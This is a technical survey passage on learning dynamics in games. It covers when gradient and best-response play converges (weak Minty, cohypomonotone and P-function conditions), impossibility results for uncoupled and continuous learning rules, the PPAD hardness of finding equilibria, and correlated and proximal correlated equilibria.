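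Diakonikolas and her coauthors proved convergence for $\rho < 1/(8L)$. In 2022, Pethick and colleagues extended the range to $1/(2L)$ and allowed constraints on the players' choices. Both results hold from any starting point and guarantee that at least one trial profile in the first $k$ rounds has slopes of size at most a constant times $1/\sqrt k$. For cohypomonotone games with $\rho < 1/(2L)$, Lee and Kim showed in 2021 that, with an added pull towards the starting point, the slopes at the last profile shrink at a rate of $1/k$.

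Cohypomonotonicity is a stronger requirement than the weak Minty condition. The pricing game satisfies weak Minty with $\rho = 0$ but isn't cohypomonotone for any $\rho$. If the second price stays at 1 while the first rises just past 2, the first seller's slope falls very slightly, so the product of the price change and the slope change is negative. Dividing that product by the square of the slope change gives a ratio with no lower bound.

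### Cycles that attract play

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher showed in 2021 how min-max algorithms can converge to cycles that contain no stationary point. In one of their examples, the first player minimises and the second maximises

$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac14 y^4\right)$$

for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Without the second term, continuous play would circle $(0,0)$ at a constant distance. With it, half the squared distance changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$, so play moves outward when $y$ is between −1 and 1 and inward otherwise. Over a circle of radius $r$, $y^2$ averages $r^2/2$ and $y^4$ averages $3r^4/8$. These balance at $r = 2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.15$, and play from almost every start approaches a cycle close to that circle.

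A more sophisticated algorithm may not help. Hsieh and colleagues proved that gradient, proximal, extragradient and optimistic methods follow the same continuous path when their steps shrink to zero, so all of them can end up on such a cycle with probability close to 1.

Longer steps do converge in this game. The first player's slope is $y$, so $F(x,y)\cdot(x,y) \ge -\varepsilon y^2 \ge -\varepsilon\|F(x,y)\|^2$, and the weak Minty condition holds with $\rho = \varepsilon$. Joint steps with $\tau > 2\varepsilon$ then converge to $(0,0)$, which isn't an equilibrium because when $x = 0$ the second player would rather choose 1 or −1. The game has no equilibrium, since the first player can always gain by moving unless $y = 0$. Weak Minty, unlike Minty, doesn't guarantee that $x^*$ is an equilibrium.

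Another of their examples uses the function $x(y-0.45) + \varphi(x) - \varphi(y)$, where $\varphi(z) = z^2/4 - z^4/2 + z^6/6$. It has a stationary point near $(0.08, 0.41)$, which attracts play that starts very close to it. An unstable cycle surrounds this point, and play that starts just outside that cycle moves out to a larger, attracting one. The convergence proof for long steps doesn't cover this example. Near the stationary point, the weak Minty inequality holds only with $\rho$ of at least 0.45, but $L$ is at least 1.64 inside the larger cycle, so the proof requires $\rho$ below about 0.3.

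The need for long steps is a problem when gradients are noisy, because methods usually average out noise by shrinking their steps. Pethick and colleagues showed in 2023 that shrinking only the actual step is enough, so the trial step can stay fixed.

### A unique equilibrium that nobody reaches

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that a game has exactly one equilibrium if it satisfies the uniform P-function condition, each player's choices form an interval, and costs are convex in each player's own choice. The uniform P-function condition holds in every strongly monotone game and in every game that satisfies the influence condition.

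When costs are quadratic and choices are single numbers, $F$ is a uniform P-function exactly when its matrix of derivatives is a P-matrix. The three-player ring passes this test for every positive reaction strength $r$, because deleting any player leaves a determinant of 1 and the full determinant is $1 + r^3$, which is 28 when $r = 3$. Yet, as before, full, partial and continuous-time best responses all fail to converge when $r$ is above 2. A uniform P-function guarantees a unique equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that any of these dynamics reach it.

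The condition is still useful for network games in which players cut back when their neighbours expand. If some players react more strongly than others, the earlier test on the smallest eigenvalue of the network matrix no longer guarantees strong monotonicity. Parise and Ozdaglar show that passing the test still guarantees that $F$ is a uniform P-function when each player chooses a single number. They prove that continuous-time best-response dynamics then converge under some further assumptions.

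Arefizadeh and Nedić prove existence under still weaker conditions. Suppose choices are unconstrained, $\|F(x)\|$ grows without bound as $\|x\|$ does, and the derivative matrix $J(x)$ is invertible wherever $F(x) \neq 0$. Then $\|F\|^2$ has a minimizer, where its gradient $2J^\top F$ is zero. $F$ must also be zero there, because otherwise $J$ would be invertible and the gradient nonzero. The minimizer is therefore a stationary profile.

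The argument extends to closed convex choice sets through the map $v - \Pi(v) + F(\Pi(v))$, where $\Pi$ sends each point to the nearest allowed one. A profile is stationary exactly when it equals $\Pi(v)$ for some zero $v$ of this map. The map has kinks, so the proof needs a generalised derivative, which consists of the limits of derivatives at nearby points and the averages of those limits.

Their example has costs $x^2/2 + 2xy$ and $3xy + y^2/2$, with $x, y \ge 0$. The determinant of the derivative matrix is $1 - 6 = -5$, so the game fails both the uniform P test and the influence condition, but the new theorem applies. The equilibrium is easy to find because each player's best response is always 0. Since $F(x,y)\cdot(x,y) = x^2 + 5xy + y^2$, the game is variationally stable, and gradient play converges too.

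The existence proof also suggests finding an equilibrium by minimising $\|F\|^2$. Tatarenko and Hacker (2025), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs*, do this for games in which each player's cost is quadratic and convex in its own choice. Here $F$ is linear, so $\|F\|^2$ is convex even if the game isn't monotone. The squared norm of its gradient is at least a fixed multiple of its value (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition), so gradient descent shrinks it geometrically.

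In the ring, player $i$ would move to $x_i - \nu(F_i + 3F_{i+1})$. The second term accounts for the effect of player $i$'s choice on the next player's slope. With $\nu = 0.1$, the error falls by at least 40% per round, whereas no step length works if players follow only their own slopes. But a player has no selfish reason to include the second term, so this method can compute an equilibrium but doesn't model how people play.

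Tatarenko and Hacker also allow each player to have its own linear equations linking its choice to the others' choices. They add the squared violations of these equations to the function they minimise. If players can observe only their costs and violations, each tests four nearby points per round and sends two numbers to a coordinator, which returns the totals. The function's expected value then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. The method requires an equilibrium to exist. It doesn't extend to inequalities, because they make the minimisation problem non-convex, so the result doesn't cover the quantity game when output can't be negative.

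### Costs that are not convex in a player's own choice

If a player's cost isn't convex in its own choice, a stationary profile may not be a Nash equilibrium. In 2011, Pang and Scutari proposed studying these stationary profiles as quasi-Nash equilibria. In smooth games with convex choice sets, these are the profiles $x^*$ that satisfy the first-order condition $F(x^*)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge 0$ for every allowed $x$. If costs have kinks, the derivative of each player's cost must be nonnegative in every allowed direction.

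Every Nash equilibrium is a quasi-Nash equilibrium, but a game can have a quasi-Nash equilibrium and no Nash equilibrium. The earlier game with costs $-x^2/2 + 2xy$ and $y^2 - 2xy$, with choices between −1 and 1, is an example. The second player's best response is to copy $x$, and the first player's is to choose the endpoint opposite in sign to $y$ (either endpoint if $y = 0$). No pair of choices satisfies both, but $(0,0)$ is a quasi-Nash equilibrium. A quasi-Nash equilibrium always exists if the choice sets are closed, bounded and convex and the costs are weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of a player's choice makes that player's cost convex in that choice.

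Arefizadeh and Nedić give a condition under which a quasi-Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium when strategies are unconstrained. With the other players fixed at the equilibrium, the squared gradient norm of each player's objective must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the most the player could lower that objective by changing strategy. A player whose gradient is zero therefore can't improve. For example, the function $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$ satisfies this condition although it isn't convex.

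### Smoothing each player's cost

Xiao and Shanbhag (2026), in *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation*, study best responses when costs have kinks and players can only estimate them from random samples. They replace each player's cost with its Moreau envelope in that player's own choice:

$$f^\eta(x) = \min_z \left\{ f(z) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|z-x\|^2 \right\}.$$

Taking the envelope removes kinks. For example, the envelope of $|x|$ is the parabola $x^2/(2\eta)$ for $x$ between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and $|x| - \eta/2$ outside that range. Constraints on a player's choice can be written as an infinite cost outside the allowed set.

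If every cost is strongly convex in the player's own choice, the smoothed game has the same Nash equilibria as the original for every $\eta > 0$. This is because the slope of the envelope at $x$ is $(x - \hat x)/\eta$, where $\hat x$ is the proximal response from $x$ with step size $\eta$. The slope is zero exactly when $\hat x = x$, which for convex costs means that the player is already best-responding.

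The players then make simultaneous proximal responses in the smoothed game. To prove that these converge, Xiao and Shanbhag assume that a matrix like the one for ordinary proximal responses has spectral norm below 1. Let $\sigma_i$ be player $i$'s strong convexity constant and $L_i$ the most that a unit change in the rivals' choices can change the slope of its smoothed cost. A simple sufficient condition is

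$$(N-1)\,L_i < \frac{\sigma_i}{1+\eta\sigma_i} \quad\text{for every player } i .$$

This condition still requires weak influence between players. It allows kinked costs and games that aren't monotone, but the four-firm market violates it for every $\eta$. When the condition holds, the expected error shrinks geometrically, and the number of samples each player needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly like $N/\epsilon^2$.

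They tested this method on a four-firm market with a kink in each firm's cost. The test is easy because each firm's own curvature is above 1, while a rival's output changes the firm's slope by only 0.01 per unit. Play converged for all three values of $\eta$, but more slowly for larger values.

A second method updates one randomly chosen player at a time and requires the smoothed game to have a potential, instead of requiring weak influence. After $K$ updates, the expected squared slope at a randomly chosen round is at most a constant times $N/(\eta K)$. However, the class of games for which the paper verifies this assumption has no strategic interaction. Each player's cost is $g_i(x_i) + \sum_j h(x_j)$, so the other players' choices only add a constant to it.

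For weakly convex costs, Xiao and Shanbhag replace the smoothed cost in each response with its tangent at the current choice plus a quadratic penalty, which reduces the response to a single projected gradient step. If a similar contraction condition holds, play converges geometrically to the quasi-Nash equilibrium of the smoothed game. They note that this condition implicitly makes the game behave somewhat like a convex one.

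A quasi-Nash equilibrium of the smoothed game is only an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error proportional to $\eta$. The proof assumes that the set of possible slopes of a player's cost changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the player moves. This rules out kinks, where the slope jumps, so the result covers nonconvex costs but not the kinked ones that motivated the smoothing. Reducing $\eta$ shrinks the error, but the number of samples each player needs grows like $1/\eta^2$ when all players update at once.

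### Which conditions can someone check?

For quadratic costs, standard eigenvalue calculations can test for both monotonicity and cohypomonotonicity. If the derivative matrix is invertible, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of its inverse gives the best $\rho$. When $F$ is nonlinear, the tests must cover every profile, so a proof usually relies on a special formula for the costs.

The uniform P test is harder, even for quadratic costs. An $N$-player game with single-number choices has $2^N - 1$ determinants to check, which is over a billion for 30 players. Coxson proved in 1994 that deciding whether a matrix is a P-matrix is co-NP-complete, so a fast general test is unlikely to exist. The existence theorem of Arefizadeh and Nedić avoids the determinants, but checking its conditions can also be laborious. In their two-player example, they had to analyse four regions and the boundaries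 between them. With $N$ players who each choose a nonnegative number, there are $2^N$ regions.

The Minty condition, variational stability and weak Minty all refer to $x^*$, which is usually unknown in advance. In the pricing game the condition is easy to prove because each seller's best price is obvious. Without such structure, finding $x^*$ can be as hard as solving the game. Local variational stability is easier to check once an equilibrium is known, because it holds if the symmetric part of the derivative matrix has only positive eigenvalues there.

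Weak Minty methods also need estimates of $\rho$ and $L$ to set the trial step. A designer without them can try several step lengths and check whether the slopes shrink to zero. If they do, the result is approximately a quasi-Nash equilibrium, whether or not the weak Minty condition holds. To confirm that it's a Nash equilibrium, the designer has to check that no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice. This takes $N$ separate minimisations, which are routine when each player's cost is convex in their own choice but can be very hard otherwise.

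## Could any learning rule converge in every game?

The earlier conditions all restrict the game, but a better learning rule might make them unnecessary. Play converges in every game if each player moves straight towards its part of a chosen equilibrium $x^*$, so that $\dot x = x^* - x$. But players can follow this rule only if they already know $x^*$, which depends on everyone's payoffs. The harder question is whether any rule can converge in every game when players know less.

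### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a rule uncoupled if a player's move can depend on everyone's actions and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best responses, proximal responses, gradient steps and fictitious play are all uncoupled. Minimising $\|F\|^2$ is not uncoupled, because in the three-player ring each player needed to know the next player's slope.

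"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proves that no uncoupled rule in a certain class reaches equilibrium in every game. The class consists of smooth differential equations that depend only on the current profile, with no randomness or further memory. Small errors near the equilibrium must also die out exponentially, which means that all eigenvalues of the rule's derivative matrix there have negative real parts. The proof uses only games with a single equilibrium, so the difficulty isn't in choosing among several. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

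The proof uses a version of Jordan's game. Three players each choose between two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player, with player 1 following player 3. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ if it picks the first action and the next player picks the second, 1 if it's the other way round, and nothing if they match. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ picks the first action. Player $i$ is indifferent when

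$$x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1+a_i},$$

so each player's equilibrium probability depends on the previous player's payoffs and not on its own. If every $a_i$ is 1, all three probabilities are 1/2.

Now change $a_3$ slightly, so that the equilibrium becomes $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A convergent rule must come to rest there, so player 1 doesn't move at that profile. Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 doesn't move at that profile in the original game either. This is true for every $y$ near 1/2, so the derivative of player 1's speed with respect to its own probability is zero at the original equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the diagonal of the derivative matrix is zero. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

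Changing $a_2$ as well shows that player 1's speed can respond only to $x_2$. The derivative matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$. Unless that product is zero, at least one of them has a positive real part, and small errors grow.

The theorem holds for any family that includes every game whose payoffs are within some fixed distance of this one's, however small that distance. Uncoupled rules can still converge in narrower families. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player can learn about the others' payoffs from a restriction on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, the opponent's payoff is minus the player's own.

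### Randomness and memory

In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show that uncoupled rules can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one if players randomise and remember more than the last round. If players remember only the last round, a player who is best-responding must repeat its action, because it doesn't know the others' payoffs and the current profile might be the only equilibrium. In one of their games, which has two players with three actions each, one player would have to abandon a best response for them to reach the only pure equilibrium, so they never reach it, even if they randomise.

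A simple rule works if players remember the last two rounds. A player repeats its action if no one changed actions between those rounds and its own action is a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. Play can therefore settle only at an equilibrium, because anywhere else at least one player is not best-responding and will pick at random.

This rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1, but it can take a very long time. Suppose ten players have two actions each, and only one of the 1,024 profiles is an equilibrium. The players have to play that profile by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

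Mixed equilibria are harder to reach than pure ones. The players can search for a block of rounds in which the frequencies of their actions are close to an equilibrium, and then repeat it. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's bound gives a block of 80 rounds. Players who choose at random repeat a given 80-round block with probability about one in $10^{48}$. A block of two rounds is enough for matching pennies, but the rule has to work in every game.

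Hart and Mas-Colell describe such rules as exhaustive search. More sensible behaviour would interfere with the search. For example, if players in Jordan's game refuse to use whichever action is currently worse, they are best-responding, and their play cycles. Hart and Mansour proved in 2010 that, under any uncoupled learning rule, the number of rounds needed to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case.

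These results are about worst cases. Johnston and colleagues showed that best responses with inertia reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all many-player games that have one, although hardly any of these games have a potential.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, propose a rule for players who don't know that they have an opponent. Each player picks a mixed strategy and uses it for a "day" of many rounds, except in a few randomly chosen rounds, when they try a random action. When the day ends, the player compares the average payoff of each action they tried with the average payoff of their usual strategy. If one of the actions did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random from a grid that covers all mixed strategies. Otherwise, the player keeps the old one.

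For any two-player finite game and any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings of the rule ensure that at every sufficiently late time, play is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The players can't tell when they have found an equilibrium, and a misleading sample eventually makes one of them leave. But they spend nearly all their time close to equilibrium, because on average they stay at one much longer than they take to find one. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the players' mixed strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1, and they extended it to general finite games.

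The search becomes enormous as the number of actions grows. If each player has ten actions and the grid uses multiples of 1/20, each player has about ten million strategies, so there are about $10^{14}$ pairs. Testing each pair takes a whole day of play.

### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Even when players know all the payoffs, no continuous, memoryless learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues prove this in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), using a game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

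| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria. Written with the row first, they are 11, 13, 23, 22, 32 and 31. Each differs from the next in one player's action, as does the last from the first. The player whose action changes is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop of six line segments.

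Suppose a rule drew all play steadily onto this loop. The space of strategy profiles has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point within that space. If we ran the rule for long enough from every point the loop passes through as it shrinks, all of those points would end up in a thin ring around the original loop. The original loop would stay in the ring while the rule ran, so we could shrink it to a point without leaving the ring, which is impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere.

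The theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that this definition requires a measure of progress that falls along every path and has the same value at all the equilibria on the loop. Moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges even in this game, but it fails the requirement because play that starts near another point on the loop moves away from that point.

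The game is also exceptional, because almost any small change in its payoffs breaks the loop into a few separate equilibria. For every game without such coincidences in its payoffs, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their definition. They also prove a version of the impossibility result for approximate equilibria. It covers a set of games with positive volume, because small changes in payoffs leave the set of approximate equilibria ring-shaped. But this version requires that play can linger or recur at every approximate equilibrium and nowhere else. A rule that converges to one exact equilibrium would not meet this requirement, even though it always ends at an approximate equilibrium.

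In 2021, Letcher proved a different kind of impossibility result, for players whose costs need not be convex. A single smooth function that grows without limit in every direction has a minimum. Letcher built a two-player game in which both costs grow in this way, but the only stationary profile is a local maximum of each player's cost with respect to its own choice, so any algorithm that avoids such maxima can't converge in this game.

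A simpler game, in which the costs grow only in each player's own choice, illustrates the problem. Let the costs be

$$\tfrac14x^4 - \tfrac12x^2 + xy \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2 - xy .$$

The only stationary profile is (0, 0), where each player could do better by deviating. In continuous time, gradient play from any other starting point approaches a cycle around it. This game has no Nash equilibrium, so no learning rule could converge to one.

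### How hard equilibria are to find

In finite games, where an equilibrium always exists, the obstacle may be computation. In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that have a guaranteed solution at the end of a path. The path runs through a huge network where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, but the path can be exponentially long. A fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

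The difficulty of computing equilibria limits how quickly learning rules can converge. If players could compute every step in polynomial time and always got close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, a computer could find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating them. Every PPAD problem could then be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt.

The result still stood in 2026, when Li and Li took it as the starting point for *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their fast algorithm finds strategies for two players from which neither can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating, down from the previous limit of 1/3. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) concerns equilibria with a positive index, a sign that topologists attach to each equilibrium.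 If a learning rule's rest points are exactly the equilibria, any isolated equilibrium that attracts all nearby play must have a positive index. PPADS contains PPAD, so finding a positive-index equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of any kind.

However, nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. Such a proof would show that P differs from NP, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described that question as unsolved in late November.

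PPAD-completeness doesn't rule out a rule that converges in every game by taking exponentially many easy steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easy steps can converge to equilibrium in every game unless all PPAD problems are easy. The conjecture covers only deterministic, continuous rules, so it doesn't apply to random searches such as regret testing.

The proof covers the rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium. Computing a single step gives a line that contains this equilibrium. The line crosses only a limited number of regions of the strategy space, and the equilibria on it within each region can be found by solving linear equations. If a step were easy to compute, the equilibrium would therefore be easy to find.

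A second result covers rules with an easily computed measure of progress, such as the potential in a potential game. If such a rule and measure existed for all games, finding an equilibrium would reduce to a local search, and PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which most researchers don't believe either.

The full conjecture may be hard to prove. The usual method would be to query a hypothetical rule at many points and compute an equilibrium from the steps it returns. But the rule could take exponentially small steps in an easily computed direction, and these would reveal nothing about the equilibrium for a very long time.

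### Aiming for correlated equilibria

Another response is to aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part, and no player can gain by doing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deciding, before hearing its recommendation, to ignore the mediator and play one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

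Players can reach these sets by keeping their regret small. A player's external regret is its total cost so far minus what the best single fixed choice would have cost against the same opponents' play. If every player's average regret goes to zero, no player could have gained by switching to a fixed choice, so the frequencies of the profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To reach correlated equilibria, players also need their average swap regret to go to zero, where swap regret measures how much lower a player's cost could have been if it had consistently replaced each of its choices with another one.

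The four-firm cycle fails even the weaker test. Each firm's average cost is 0.5, whereas always producing 0.25 against the same rivals would have given it an average cost of about −0.03.

Simple uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria in finite games, as Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 and Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that coordination has to appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamics. Hart and Mansour also found that reaching a correlated equilibrium doesn't take the exponential amount of communication that reaching a Nash equilibrium does.

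A coarse correlated equilibrium can leave players with obvious improvements. In the two-firm quantity game, suppose a coin flip decides whether the firms produce (5/6, 1/2) or (1/2, 5/6). Each firm's average cost is −2/9, and neither can lower it by switching to a fixed output. But a firm that is about to produce 5/6 knows that its rival will produce 1/2, so it would lower its cost by producing 3/4 instead. Correlated equilibrium rules this out, but no one knows an efficient way to compute one in general games with convex costs. For games with several stages, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that the task is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't settle whether an efficient algorithm exists.

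Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) propose a concept between the two in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*. They compare each choice $x_t$ with $p_t$, a proximal response from $x_t$ with $\tau = 1$. This response replaces the player's cost with any function $f$ that an analyst picks to describe a possible deviation. Proximal regret is the player's actual total cost minus the total cost of playing $p_t$ instead. If every player's average proximal regret vanishes for all $f$, the frequencies approach the set of proximal correlated equilibria.

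If $f$ is infinite everywhere except at one point, $p_t$ is always that point, so proximal regret includes external regret. With $f(z) = \tfrac12(z - \tfrac23)^2$, each choice moves halfway towards 2/3. In the coin example, this turns 5/6 into 3/4 and 1/2 into 7/12. These are the best responses, so the coin arrangement isn't a proximal correlated equilibrium. The quantity game's Nash equilibrium is its only proximal correlated equilibrium for any number of firms. When choices are single numbers, a proximal deviation can't reverse the order of two choices, whereas swap regret allows any replacement.

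Ordinary gradient descent keeps proximal regret small for every $f$ at once. Let $M(x)$ be the smallest value of $f(z) + \tfrac12\|z-x\|^2$ over all allowed $z$, let $g_t$ be the slope of the player's cost in round $t$, and let $\eta$ be the step length. The point $p_t$ is still a candidate in the next round's minimisation, so

$$M(x_{t+1}) \le f(p_t) + \tfrac12\|x_{t+1}-p_t\|^2 \le M(x_t) - \eta\, g_t\cdot(x_t - p_t) + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|^2 .$$

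For convex costs, the regret in round $t$ is at most $g_t\cdot(x_t-p_t)$. Summing over $T$ rounds cancels all but the first and last values of $M$. With a suitable $\eta$, total regret is at most $GD\sqrt T$, where $G$ is the largest slope and $D$ the greatest distance between two allowed choices. Zinkevich proved the same bound for external regret in 2003.

The guarantee concerns the frequencies of play over the whole history, so play itself can keep circling. In the matching-pennies version of the pursuit game, players who take simultaneous gradient steps of fixed length stay far from equilibrium, even though their average regret is small when the steps are short.

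### Cycles as predictions

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed that the meaning of a game is whatever its dynamics settle into, even if that is a cycle rather than an equilibrium. This proposal is most convincing for games like Shapley's, where the equilibrium is unstable and different rules lead play to the same cycle. If players spent equal time at each of the cycle's six profiles, the frequencies would form a correlated equilibrium in which each player earns an average of 1/2 per round, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

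Under fictitious play, the runs keep growing, so the frequencies never settle. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a remedy by Benaïm and colleagues, in which players give recent actions more weight. The time average of play then converges to a single point. Benaïm and colleagues propose this point as a prediction in place of the equilibrium and argue that it fits behaviour better. Several laboratory studies have explored the idea.

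However, a cycle is an unreliable prediction if players can notice it. On the second lap of Shapley's cycle, the row player earns nothing for 44 rounds in a row while the column player repeats the same action, though the row player could earn 1 per round by switching. A row player who noticed this would switch at once, which would change the cycle. Players who notice that they are at a Nash equilibrium have no such reason to switch, because none of them can gain by deviating alone.

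Cycles can also depend on details that the game doesn't specify. The four-firm market cycles when firms move simultaneously but converges when they take turns. In some variants of Shapley's game, play is chaotic, so there is no cycle to predict. People didn't follow the four-firm cycle in the experiment by Huck and colleagues, where total output stayed close to the equilibrium.
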